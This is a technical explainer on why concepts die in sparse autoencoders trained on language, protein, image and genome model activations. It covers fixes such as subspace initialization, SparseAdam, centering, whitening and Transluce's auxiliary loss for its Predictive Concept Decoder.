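Suppose all inputs lie on the horizontal axis and k is 1. Concept A's encoder row and decoder column are both (0.8, 0.6), and concept B's are both (0.6, 0.8). On the input (2, 0), A scores 1.6 and B scores 1.2, so only A fires. Its reconstruction is (1.28, 0.96), which has an unwanted vertical part. Training removes that part by turning A's column toward the horizontal axis. If columns have length 1, A's score eventually rises to 2, while B gets no gradient and stays at 1.2. B gets no gradient from other inputs either, because A outranks it whenever both scores are positive. Simon and colleagues describe this situation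 in real activations, where a concept that follows the same pattern as a stronger one, but with smaller scores, peaks when the stronger one does and never outranks it.

A rough calculation shows how large the disadvantage can be. Suppose 60% of the directions have equal variance, the rest have none, and scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of a random direction's scores is then 77% of that for a direction wholly in the filled space. If all the live concepts in a dictionary of 32,768 now lie in the filled space, a concept that still has its random direction reaches the top 50 on about 1 input in 15,000, compared with 1 in 655 for an average concept. The live concepts also learn specific patterns in the data, which makes them even harder to outrank.

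This disadvantage affects every concept about equally at the start, so differences between concepts must develop during training. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, low rank left many concepts dead before training only when the effective rank was below about 2% of the dimension, and the effective rank of attention outputs is far above that.

A check in the revised paper supports this account. In both standard and specially initialized dictionaries, no live concept had a cosine similarity above 0.15 with the nearly empty part of the space. A random direction would have a similarity of about 0.3 even if that part had only a tenth of the dimensions, so the live concepts had probably turned away from it during training.

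The first version of the paper called low rank a fundamental cause of dead concepts. The revised version still calls it a key factor but says the causal mechanism is unresolved and could involve the optimizer or competition between concepts. The best evidence that the mismatch matters comes from changing only the concepts' starting directions.

### Active Subspace Initialization

Active Subspace Initialization starts every concept in the part of the space where the activations vary most:

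1. Collect a sample of activation vectors and subtract their mean.
2. Find the principal directions with a singular value decomposition, and keep the strongest 768 of the 4,096.
3. Draw random decoder columns as usual.
4. Project each column onto the space of the 768 directions, which removes everything outside it.
5. Choose the length of the columns that gives the lowest reconstruction error at the start.
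6. Copy the columns into the encoder as its rows, set the biases to zero and train as usual.

For example, if the method keeps the first two of three dimensions, a random column (0.6, 0, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0, 0), and rescaling to length 1 gives (1, 0, 0). The method changes neither the activations nor the loss, so training can still move a concept out of the chosen space. It adds almost no computation, because it does the decomposition only once.

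Any number of directions from 256 to 2,048 worked well. With far fewer directions, the initial concepts may be too crowded and miss part of what they are meant to reconstruct. Starting the concepts in a random subspace of the same size made every measure worse, so the improvement must come from the choice of directions.

The next table compares three ways of training dictionaries of 32,768 concepts for attention outputs. Error is the normalized squared error of the reconstruction, and "new start" means Active Subspace Initialization without AuxK.

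| Layer | Dead, standard | Dead, AuxK | Dead, new start | Error, standard | Error, AuxK | Error, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.3287 | 0.2980 | 0.2888 |
| Llama, 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.3337 | 0.3224 | 0.3168 |
| Llama, 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.2130 | 0.2024 | 0.2014 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 | 0.3123 | 0.2885 | 0.2853 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 | 0.3009 | 0.2813 | 0.2809 |

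The new initialization had the lowest error in all five layers, though only barely in the last. It left many concepts dead in layer 7 of Llama, perhaps because the researchers used 768 directions in every layer and layer 7 has the lowest effective rank of the three Llama layers.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also tried the method on Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. The share of dead parameters fell from 68.4% to 40.5%, and the error from 0.130 to 0.121.

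The method helps little where the activations already fill most of the space, as in the residual stream at layer 15. It also stops helping if training begins with many active concepts and gradually reduces the number, as in Anthropic's January 2025 setup. While the number of active concepts is about half the number of entries in the activations, the concepts drift out of the chosen space. The researchers suggest training on only the strongest principal directions until few concepts are active, then continuing in the full space. The method also has trouble when the rank is very low. Simon and colleagues found that with the genome model Evo1, it worked only with one or two starting directions.

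### Stale momentum

At 1 million concepts, the new initialization still left many concepts dead. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to stale momentum, which earlier work led by Trenton Bricken had identified as a cause of dead units. It arises in Adam, the usual optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight w. Leaving out a tiny constant and a correction for the first steps, its update is

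$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad q \leftarrow 0.999\,q + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt q},$$

where g is the gradient and η the learning rate. The average m, called momentum, smooths the direction of the updates. Dividing by √q keeps their size steady when gradients are large or small.

By these formulas, both averages shrink while a concept is silent, because its gradient is zero, although the paper describes momentum as accumulating. The trouble comes at the next firing, when m rises faster than q. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 in every batch, so m and q are both 1 and each update has size η. The concept then falls silent for 10,000 batches, and both averages drop almost to zero. If it then fires in one batch with a gradient of 1, m rises to 0.1 but q only to about 0.001. The update is η × 0.1/√0.001, or about three times the normal size.

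The concept may then stop firing again, but m shrinks by only a tenth per batch, so the weight keeps moving in the same direction. That one firing moves the weight by about 31η in total. A single batch can therefore push a rare concept far from where it was useful, perhaps so far that it never fires again.

*SparseAdam*, a version of Adam in the widely used neural network library PyTorch, updates a weight and its averages only where the gradient is not zero. In the example, m and q would stay at 1 while the concept was not firing, and the single firing would move the weight by η and no further. A concept that never fires gets no gradient, so SparseAdam can keep concepts from dying but cannot revive dead ones by itself.

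Stale momentum should matter more in larger dictionaries. With k = 50 and batches of 4,096 tokens, an average concept fires about six times per batch in a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, but only about once in five batches in a dictionary of 1 million. Most concepts in the larger dictionary therefore get no gradient in most batches, even when they are working normally.

As expected, the new initialization with SparseAdam left fewer than 1% of the million concepts dead and had the lowest reconstruction error at large sizes. The initialization alone reduced the dead share from 87%, but not as far as AuxK did, and adding SparseAdam accounts for the rest of the drop. SparseAdam was tested only with the new initialization, so the comparison does not show how well it would have done with an ordinary one.

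Practitioners have also reported fixing dead concepts with two other optimizers, Muon and Signum. Signum uses only the sign of each weight's momentum, so every weight moves by the same amount. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. These reports are informal and include no explanation of why the optimizers help. The same practitioners had success steadily lowering k during training, but that may not combine well with Active Subspace Initialization.

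### What revived concepts add

In the largest dictionaries, AuxK left fewer concepts dead than the new initialization alone, but its reconstructions were worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the concepts revived by AuxK contribute little to reconstruction. AuxK also had the highest error of the methods they compared for a given number of live concepts.

The smaller dictionaries support a weaker version of this conclusion. At layer 7, the new start left 16% fewer live concepts than AuxK but had a 3% lower error. At layer 15, both methods kept nearly every concept alive, so the higher error with AuxK cannot be due to dead concepts.

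But AuxK also improved on standard training. In the five layers in the table, it reduced error by 67% to 98% as much as the new start did. The figure was lower when k was higher. At layer 15 with k = 70, where standard training already kept 73% of concepts alive, AuxK achieved only about a third of the new start's improvement. Revived concepts therefore seem to add less when more of the dictionary is already working.

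These comparisons also cannot show that the revived concepts cause AuxK's higher error. A better starting direction may improve concepts that would have survived anyway, and AuxK's extra loss may affect how live concepts learn. Removing the revived concepts from a trained dictionary and measuring the increase in error would test their contribution more directly.

The revised paper's quality checks compare the new start with standard training, not with AuxK. In a blind rating of 50 concepts from each, 31 from the new start and 30 from standard training had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The extra live concepts did not noticeably lower the average quality, although samples this small could miss a difference of nearly 20 percentage points. The new start also had a slightly lower reconstruction error on the weak directions it had left out, at 0.00334 compared with 0.00350 for standard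 training.

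## AlphaFold3, ESM3 and other models with a large constant offset

Active Subspace Initialization helps when activations vary in too few directions. In many biology and vision models, the problem is instead that a large part of every activation vector hardly varies. Simon and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained top-k autoencoders with identical settings on a range of networks. Almost no concepts died on GPT-2, but more than 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The researchers found that large constant values silence most of the concepts before the first training step, rather than disrupting training gradually as the team had expected.

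### A score with a fixed part

Let μ be the average activation vector over all inputs. If all biases are zero, the score of concept i has two parts:

$$u_i = w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input, so all the information about the input is in the second part, the signal. But whether the concept fires depends on the sum of the two.

For example, take the four inputs (11, 0), (10, 1), (9, 0) and (10, −1), whose mean is (10, 0), and a dictionary of three concepts with k = 1.

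| Concept | Encoder row | Shift | Signal on the four inputs | Score on the four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 8 | 0.8, 0.6, −0.8, −0.6 | 8.8, 8.6, 7.2, 7.4 |
| 2 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −8 | −0.8, −0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | −8.8, −8.6, −7.2, −7.4 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |

Concept 1 fires on every input. Concept 2 is dead because its score is always negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. Concept 3 has a positive score on the second input, but concept 1 scores higher, so TopK removes concept 3 and it is dead too. Without the shifts, concept 1 would fire on the first input, concept 3 on the second, and concept 2 on the other two.

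Outlier severity measures how large the constant part is compared with the varying part:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry of the activation vector. In the example, μ has length 10 and σ has length 1, so γ is 10.

### Where the offset comes from

A single entry in an activation vector can produce a very large offset. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes an autoencoder trained on activations from Bird-MAE, a network for birdsong recordings. About 80% of the autoencoder's concepts were dead from the start of training. Each activation vector had 1,024 entries. One ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The large value first appeared in the output of the network's first MLP block and persisted through all later layers.

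Such entries seem to help the network. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found them in several large language models, including Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, and argue that they control the scale of the other entries. A transformer normalizes the activation vector before each block by dividing it by a measure of its length. The vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so dividing by length turns its first two entries into 0.6 and 0.8. If the third entry were 12, the length would be 13, and the first two would become about 0.23 and 0.31. The network then multiplies the large entry by a very small learned weight, so the entry itself contributes little to the block.

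To test whether networks need these large values, Qiu and colleagues capped activations while training a language model with 2 billion parameters. Training diverged with a cap of 100, largely because the cap cut extreme values on a few special tokens, not because it cut the constant entries. In a version of the network with fewer such extremes, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss was only slightly higher than without a cap.

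Removing the constant entries from a trained network can do much more damage. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized and continuous embedding compressions of protein sequence and structure*, studied ESMFold, which predicts protein structures from the activations of the protein language model ESM2. Three entries of these activations were far larger than the rest for every protein. Setting them to zero lowered the average accuracy of the predicted structures from 0.97 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An autoencoder can avoid this damage by subtracting the offset before encoding and adding it back to the reconstruction, which leaves the network's own activations unchanged.

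### Predicting the dead share

γ determines the share of concepts that are dead at the start of training. Each encoder row starts as a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The dot product of such a row with a fixed vector follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. The shifts of different concepts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. An input typically lies at a distance of about ‖σ‖ from the mean, so the signals have a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.

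A concept with a negative shift can still fire if its signal is large enough on at least one of the N inputs in the sample. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The highest of N signals is then about C standard deviations above zero, where

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right).$$

On average, one signal in N exceeds this value. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. A concept is dead by ReLU if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, since even its highest signal would not lift the score above zero. Dividing this limit by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

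$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The √d cancels, so the formula applies equally to AlphaFold3, whose activation vectors have 384 entries, and to networks with 4,096.

Under top-k selection, a concept has to outrank others as well as score above zero. When γ is large, the shifts differ between concepts much more than the signals vary, so almost the same k concepts win on every input. The score needed to join them is about t_k‖μ‖/√d, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) and n is the number of concepts. The same argument then gives

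$$P(\text{never in the top } k) = \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This share includes the concepts that are dead by ReLU. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is about 2.42. At γ = 8, for example, C/γ is 0.53, so the formulas give Φ(−0.53) ≈ 0.30 and Φ(1.89) ≈ 0.97.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | – |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

At γ = 1, the formula predicts that less than one of the 8,192 concepts is dead by ReLU. The top-k formula does not apply there because the signals are large enough to change the ranking from one input to the next. As γ grows without limit, the share of concepts dead by ReLU approaches one half, because a random direction is equally likely to point toward the offset or away from it. The share dead under top-k approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2%, which would leave only 64 concepts alive, all firing on every input.

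Testing on more inputs barely changes the share of concepts that are dead for this reason, whereas it can reveal rare concepts that seemed dead for lack of data. Raising N from 10,000 to 1 million raises C from 3.72 to 4.75, and at γ = 8 the predicted dead share for ReLU falls only from 32% to 28%. In measurements on several kinds of networks, the dead share levelled off at about 100,000 inputs.

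### Where the formulas are less accurate

The derivation assumes that the encoder rows are random, that the inputs are roughly independent and that each concept's signal follows a bell curve. Dependence between inputs should matter little, since C changes slowly with N. The bell-curve assumption matters more, because if extreme signals are more common than in a bell curve, they can make a concept fire despite a strongly negative shift.

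Activations in the middle layers of the protein language model ESM3 have heavy tails. For a random direction at layer 29, the highest of 100,000 signals was typically 8.0 standard deviations above zero instead of 4.3. With C = 8, the ReLU formula would predict 16% dead-by-ReLU concepts at γ = 8 instead of 30%. On the affected layers of ESM3 and a version of ESM2, Simon and colleagues found 5% to 15% fewer dead-by-ReLU concepts than predicted. They therefore treat the formula as a useful upper bound and suggest checking the activations for heavy tails, which takes a single pass over the data.

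Differences in length between activation vectors can also make γ misleading. Doubling an input doubles every concept's score, so with zero biases it changes neither the signs nor the ranking of the scores. But it can change γ a lot. For example, the inputs (10, 1), (10, −1), (100, 10) and (100, −10) have mean (55, 0) and a σ of length 45.6, so γ is only 1.2. Scaling all four to the same length raises γ to 10, although the same concepts fire as before.

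Simon and colleagues therefore normalize each activation vector before measuring γ, but train the autoencoders on the original activations. Normalizing matters most for vision models. In DINOv3-7B, a large image network, it raised γ by a median factor of 5.3. Without normalization, layers with a higher γ tended to have fewer dead concepts (rank correlation −0.61), because the layers with the largest offsets also had the most uneven vector lengths.

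### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues measured γ and the share of dead concepts at the start of training for 454 layers from 19 networks that process text, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead concepts was 0.82 for concepts dead by ReLU and 0.89 for those dead by TopK.

A correlation across networks could have another cause, such as the type of data, so the researchers also used synthetic activations, in which they could change the offset alone. Each activation vector had 50 entries and combined 5 of 100 known directions, with a constant added to one entry. The dead share rose with γ for every dictionary size and every value of k tested. It followed the same curves when the offset stayed fixed and the variation around it changed, so the dead share depends on the ratio between the two.

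The formulas predict the same dead share for one large entry as for several smaller ones with the same combined length. For example, ten entries with a mean of 316 each give about the same γ as a single entry with a mean of 1,000.

### How training revives concepts

The formulas describe only the start of training. An autoencoder can in principle remove the offset by learning it as its shared bias b, which it subtracts from every input. For this reason, Stevens advises readers of the practical guide *Training SAEs* (last updated in November 2025) not to worry about subtracting the mean.

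That advice is reasonable when the offset is small. In the synthetic experiments, b reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 training steps when γ was 5 or less. After 2 million steps, or about 8 billion inputs, b had reached only about 90% of the mean when γ was near 20, and 50% to 70% when γ was 30 or more. In that last range, 75% to 90% of the concepts were still dead.

Concepts that are dead by TopK can revive without a change in b, when the scores of the live concepts fall. At γ = 20, most of them revived within about 200,000 steps, and freezing b hardly changed this. But freezing b kept the concepts that are dead by ReLU dead for the whole run, because only a change in b can lift their scores above zero.

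There are two reasons why b learns so slowly. The first is that the effect of changing an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, but the effect of changing b does not. Suppose one entry of the activations is always 1,000. Changing a concept's weight on that entry by 0.001 changes the concept's score by 1. If that weight is 1, changing b by 0.001 changes the score by only 0.001. If each update moves b by 0.001, b needs a million updates to reach the offset of 1,000.

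The optimizer does not cause this difference. In a test where every parameter moved by the same amount at each step, the concepts learned to reconstruct the offset within a few thousand steps, however large it was. After a million steps, b had covered about 60% of an offset of length 10 and had barely moved toward one of length 200.

The second reason is that once the live concepts reconstruct the offset, little error remains to train b. When Simon and colleagues froze the concepts and trained only b, at γ = 20, b reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the concepts were learning too, b had reached only 87% after a million steps.

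The time to recovery therefore depends on the actual length of the offset, while the share of concepts dead at the start depends on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of their concepts dead, as the top-k formula predicts. But AlphaFold3's offset is about 80,000 long, compared with 500 for ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of the concepts were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. The AlphaFold3 figure is higher here than in the comparison with GPT-2, probably because the share of dead concepts without centering varies widely with the learning rate.

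### Deaths that recovery causes

The process that revives concepts dead by TopK also kills others. Concepts that point along the offset fire on every input. Their decoder columns have a fixed length of 1, so their outputs have to grow very large to reconstruct a long offset. Once they have learned to reconstruct it, their outputs fall again. This lowers the score needed to reach the top k, so other concepts can reach it. But the same downward push carries some live concepts below zero, making them dead by ReLU.

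Simon and colleagues call this collateral death, and it becomes more common as γ rises. The table gives the changes, in percentage points of the dictionary, during the period when concepts dead by TopK revived fastest.

| Activations | Fall in dead by TopK | Rise in dead by ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, γ = 14 | 52 | 15 |
| Synthetic, γ = 30 | 32 | 31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 37 | 79 | 76 |

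In the last two rows, the total number of dead concepts hardly changes, although many die and many revive. The newly dead concepts are also harder to revive than the ones that revived. After 100,000 steps, b had covered less than 0.3% of the offset on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (an image generator), AlphaFold3 and a late layer of ESM3.

AuxK, the extra loss from OpenAI's recipe, prevented nearly all collateral deaths in the synthetic experiments up to a γ of about 20. It gives a gradient to concepts that have positive scores but miss the top k, which keeps their scores above zero while the scores around them fall. At γ = 30 it no longer helped, because scores fell too steeply.

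AuxK cannot revive concepts that were dead by ReLU from the start, because their scores are permanently negative and AuxK's own ReLU blocks the gradient for negative scores. As γ rises, these concepts make up a larger share of the dead concepts, so AuxK can help with a smaller share of them. AuxK also did not make b learn faster.

Ghost gradients also fail to revive concepts that died because of an offset. Simon and colleagues have not established why, but they suspect that a large offset makes the scores so negative that these gradients are too small to help.

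### Centering the activations

Instead of waiting for b to learn the mean, one can start it there. The score then becomes

$$u_i = w_i\cdot(x-\mu) + b_{\text{enc},i},$$

and the fixed part disappears. In the three-concept example, every concept is then alive from the start. Centering this way costs nothing extra while the autoencoder runs, because the autoencoder subtracts b anyway.

Before this explanation was available, Gao and colleagues had followed Bricken and colleagues in starting b at the geometric median of the data, so OpenAI's recipe protected against large offsets. Later autoencoders from Anthropic did not start b this way, but the bias rule Anthropic published in January 2025 achieves something similar, because each concept's own bias compensates for its shift. The shared b still starts at zero, so the concepts have to reconstruct the offset themselves until b learns it.

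The next table gives the share of concepts that never reached the top k at the start of training, with a dictionary of 8,192 concepts and k = 64. Each row covers one network and shows the layer that had the most dead concepts after centering.

| Network | Data | Effective rank, share of dimension | Dead, uncentered | Dead, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Text | 37.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
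| GPT-2 | Text | 45.5% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-B | Images | 2.9% | 86.4% | 1.0% |
| ESM2-650M | Proteins | 7.9% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| AlphaFold3 | Proteins | 8.1% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.4% | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| Evo1 | Genomes | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% |

In five of the seven networks, centering leaves at most 1% of the concepts dead. At layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, ordinary training ended with about 75% of concepts dead and AuxK with about 25%, while centering kept the share near zero throughout training.

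Normalizing each activation vector was less effective than centering. It reduced the share of dead concepts at this layer to about 20%, but the autoencoder found fewer biological concepts than with ordinary training. Giving all the vectors the same length does not remove an offset they share. OSU NLP Group solved the Bird-MAE problem by recording activations after one of the network's own normalization layers, but that layer also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which was close to zero for the outlier. However, an autoencoder trained on these activations describes the input to the next MLP block instead of the residual stream.

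The choice of center also matters, because a few tokens with extremely long vectors can pull the mean far away from the others. If 99 tokens have a value of 10 and one has a value of 1,000, the mean is 19.9. Subtracting it leaves the typical token at −9.9, so the offset is almost as large as before but points the other way. On one layer of DINOv3-B, 57.6% of concepts were dead without centering, 91.7% with the mean subtracted and none with the geometric median subtracted. The mean and the geometric median were nearly the same for 15 of the 19 networks. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default and estimate it from only 500 tokens.

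### More live concepts or better ones

To check whether centering also made the dictionary more useful, Simon and colleagues looked for known biological properties among the concepts learned from layer 24 of ESM3. They took 187 properties from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, and counted a property as found if at least one concept predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7.

| Concepts in dictionary | Properties found, uncentered | Properties found, centered |
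|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary found 100 properties, while an uncentered one with four times as many units found 73. Quadrupling the uncentered dictionary added only 12 properties, as one would expect if most of the new units were dead. The 187 properties came from a list of 833 and were ones that an earlier study had detected at least moderately well in ESM2. The test therefore favors properties that autoencoders are known to find, but this applies equally to both kinds of dictionary.

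The synthetic data allow a stricter test, because the true directions are known. The researchers matched each true direction to the most similar direction in the dictionary. At γ = 40, the average cosine similarity was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without it, and centering lowered the reconstruction error about tenfold.

Another test used a separate network to measure how much the inputs that most strongly activate a concept resemble one another. In an uncentered ESM3 dictionary of 8,192 concepts, about 1,400 were alive and the rest scored zero. With centering, roughly 5,000 scored above zero, and twice as many as before scored above 0.5. Since centering left almost no dead concepts at this layer, about 3,000 of the live ones apparently had no measurable common theme. Centering therefore produced many more useful concepts, but the increase was smaller than the drop in dead ones.

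### Evo1 and whitening

Centering left many concepts dead in Evo1, a genome model, although the plain-language summary that Simon and colleagues wrote for ICML describes it as eliminating dead concepts in every model tested. Evo1's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, but four principal components hold 99% of the variance. With centering, 73% of concepts at layer 14 were dead at the start of training and about 58% were dead at the end, all because their scores never reached the top k. Once the offset is removed, a concept's score must vary enough to reach the top k, and most random directions contain too little of those four components for that. The median live concept had 2.9 times the score variance of the median dead one.

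PCA whitening removes this inequality. It finds the principal directions of the centered data and divides the component along each one by its standard deviation:

$$x_{\text{white}} = D^{-1/2}E^{\top}(x-\mu),$$

where the columns of E are the principal directions and D holds their variances. If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, an input with components 20 and 2 becomes (2, 2). Every direction then has a variance of 1, and random encoder rows compete on equal terms.

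Whitening left no dead concepts at the start of training in any of the 19 networks. When the differences in variance in Evo1 were reduced step by step, the dead share reached zero at about 60% of full whitening on a log scale, which shrinks a 1,000-fold difference in variance to about 16-fold. Rescaling the vector's original entries without first finding the principal directions lowered the dead share only from 73% to 49%, because the entries remained strongly correlated.

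Simon and colleagues recommend measuring effective rank to decide whether centering is enough, and suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. This threshold is only a rough warning sign. In their comparison, eight of the 19 networks had a layer below 2%. After centering, more than 20% of concepts were still dead in five of those layers, but less than 3% were dead in the other three. Except in Evo1, the layers where many concepts stayed dead were all first layers, where researchers seldom train autoencoders.

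Whitening makes an error in a weak direction count as much as one in a strong direction, so the autoencoder has to use some of its concepts for directions that may be mostly noise. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) avoids part of this problem by giving the encoder whitened activations but converting the reconstruction back to the original scale before calculating the error.

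The tests of whitening used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with both ReLU and top-k autoencoders. Whitening raised the accuracy of identifying a known property of a text from a single concept from about 75% to 81%, but the reconstruction explained about 5% less of the variance. Whitening substantially improved ReLU autoencoders, but not top-k ones, on a test of removing misleading cues from a classifier. These results concern the quality of concepts in ordinary language models, so it is uncertain whether the same trade-off holds for a network as extreme as Evo1.

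### Deaths that begin during training

Centering and whitening change where concepts start, but a concept that starts well can still die later. Simon and colleagues trained centered ReLU autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 3.5. No concepts were dead at the start, but with the strongest L1 penalty they tried, about 80% had died by the end. Ghost gradients helped with some of these deaths. A learning rate that is too high can also make concepts overshoot early in training and stop activating.

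Lowering k during training can also kill concepts, although Makhzani and Frey introduced such a schedule to keep units in use. The risk comes in the later steps, because each reduction in k raises the score a concept needs to fire.

An autoencoder can also have few dead concepts because it fails to keep the layer sparse. In JumpReLU autoencoders, a concept fires only if its score exceeds a threshold. With centering, these autoencoders had no dead concepts on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but more than 640 concepts fired on an average input, ten times the intended number.

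## Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoder

The Predictive Concept Decoder, which Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce published in December 2025, learns its concepts by predicting text, whereas the autoencoders in the last four sections learn theirs by reconstructing activations. In a training run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of its 32,768 concepts died. AuxK required too much computation for this design, so the researchers wrote their own extra loss, which kept more than 90% of the concepts active.

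### Learning concepts by prediction

The system answers questions about another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by reading its activations. An encoder takes the activation vector a for each token at layer 15, which has 4,096 entries, and keeps the 16 highest-scoring concepts. It then turns these into a new vector,

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where column e_i of W_emb is what concept i adds when it fires. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of additional trainable weights. It receives a′ in place of ordinary input and never sees a itself.

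Training uses passages of web text cut into three parts of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two parts, and the encoder turns its activations on the second part into concepts. The decoder then has to predict each token s_t of the third part from those concepts and the tokens before it:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p\big(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,a'_1,\dots,a'_{16}\big).$$

If the first part mentions a bread recipe and the third returns to the oven, the decoder can get information about the bread only through the concepts.

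In the Predictive Concept Decoder, a′ need not resemble a, whereas a sparse autoencoder's output has to match its input entry by entry. A concept is useful if it improves the prediction of later words, so a strong pattern in the activations that doesn't help predict them contributes nothing, even though an autoencoder would have to represent it.

Dead concepts get stuck in the same way, though. For one token, the gradient on a concept's encoder row is

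$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \Big(e_i\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a'}\Big)\,g_i\,a,$$

where g_i is again 1 if the concept fires and 0 if it is silent. Only the first factor has changed, because it now comes back through the whole decoder. The encoder has no ReLU, so a dead concept here is always one that other concepts outrank.

After this training, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train only the decoder to answer questions, such as whether Llama is assuming anything about the user's gender. Any concept that is dead by then is not trained further.

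### The decline over a long run

Without the extra loss, the number of active concepts dropped substantially during training. The method flags a concept as inactive when it has not ranked among the top 16 on any of the last million tokens. An average concept would fire about 490 times in that window, so a flagged concept is either dead or very rare. The window is a tenth as long as OpenAI's, so the percentages of dead concepts are not directly comparable.

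The encoder rows and the columns of W_emb started in the same directions, as in OpenAI's recipe. This initialization probably helps less here than in an autoencoder, because the decoder receives a′ at its first layer, where a partial copy of layer 15 is not especially useful. The decline also differs from the pattern Gao and colleagues saw on GPT-2 small, where the number of dead concepts rose early and then generally fell.

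Prediction may need fewer concepts than reconstruction, much as class labels can. By the last token of a passage, the decoder has seen the 15 tokens before it and can guess a good deal from those alone. But having a third of concepts dead is not unusual for this part of Llama. Wang, Ge and colleagues found 45.7% of concepts dead in a standard autoencoder of the same size, with k = 32, on the base model's layer 15 residual stream. The two training runs differ too much to rank the two methods, but they give no sign that training on prediction leaves unusually many concepts dead.

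### A pull toward the input

For each activation vector, the extra loss takes the k_aux inactive concepts whose encoder rows have the largest dot product with it. If I is this set, the loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\varepsilon}{k_{\text{aux}}}\sum_{i\in I} w_i\cdot a,$$

with ε = 0.0001 and k_aux = 500. The gradient on each selected row is −(ε/k_aux)a, so a step with learning rate η adds ηεa/k_aux to the row. This raises the concept's score on that input by ηε‖a‖²/k_aux, whatever the live concepts are doing.

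AuxK also moves a dead concept's encoder row along the input, but the size and sign of its step depend on whether the concept's decoder column matches what the live concepts missed. To compare the two methods, take the input (2, 3) with k = 1 and a live concept A, whose encoder row and decoder column are both (1, 0). A scores 2 and, in an autoencoder, leaves the error (0, 3). Two other concepts, B and C, are dead. B's decoder column is (0, 1), which points along the error, and C's is (1, 0), the same as A's. The table shows one step of each method. It uses ηε/k_aux = 0.01, far above the real value, and for AuxK, α = 1/32 and a learning rate of 0.1.

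| Dead concept | Encoder row | Score | Row and score after Transluce's loss | Row and score after AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 0.2) | 0.60 | (0.02, 0.23), 0.73 | (0.03, 0.245), 0.80 |
| C | (0.2, 0) | 0.40 | (0.22, 0.03), 0.53 | (0.195, −0.0075), 0.37 |

AuxK raises B and lowers C, because A already supplies what C would add. Transluce's loss raises both scores by 0.13.

Transluce's loss, unlike AuxK, never levels off, so it keeps raising a dead concept's score until the concept fires and leaves the inactive list. It also works on negative scores, where AuxK's ReLU can block the gradient. But it doesn't train e_i, so when a concept is revived, the decoder at first receives a vector that has had no recent training. AuxK avoids this by training the decoder column before the concept comes back.

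Huang and colleagues report that training was not very sensitive to ε or k_aux. The result for ε would make sense if they used Adam, which keeps its updates about the same size when gradients are scaled up or down. A dead concept's encoder row gets its only gradient from this loss, so doubling ε would hardly change how fast the row moves. This may not hold for every value of ε, because Gao and colleagues found that it fails for very small gradients unless the tiny constant in Adam's formula is smaller still.

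### Better scores and wider coverage

Huang and colleagues judged the concepts in two ways, one of which was an interpretability score. An automated system writes a description of a concept based on the text that most activates it. A second model then uses the description to predict the concept's activations on new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Huang and colleagues report the average score over 400 randomly chosen concepts.

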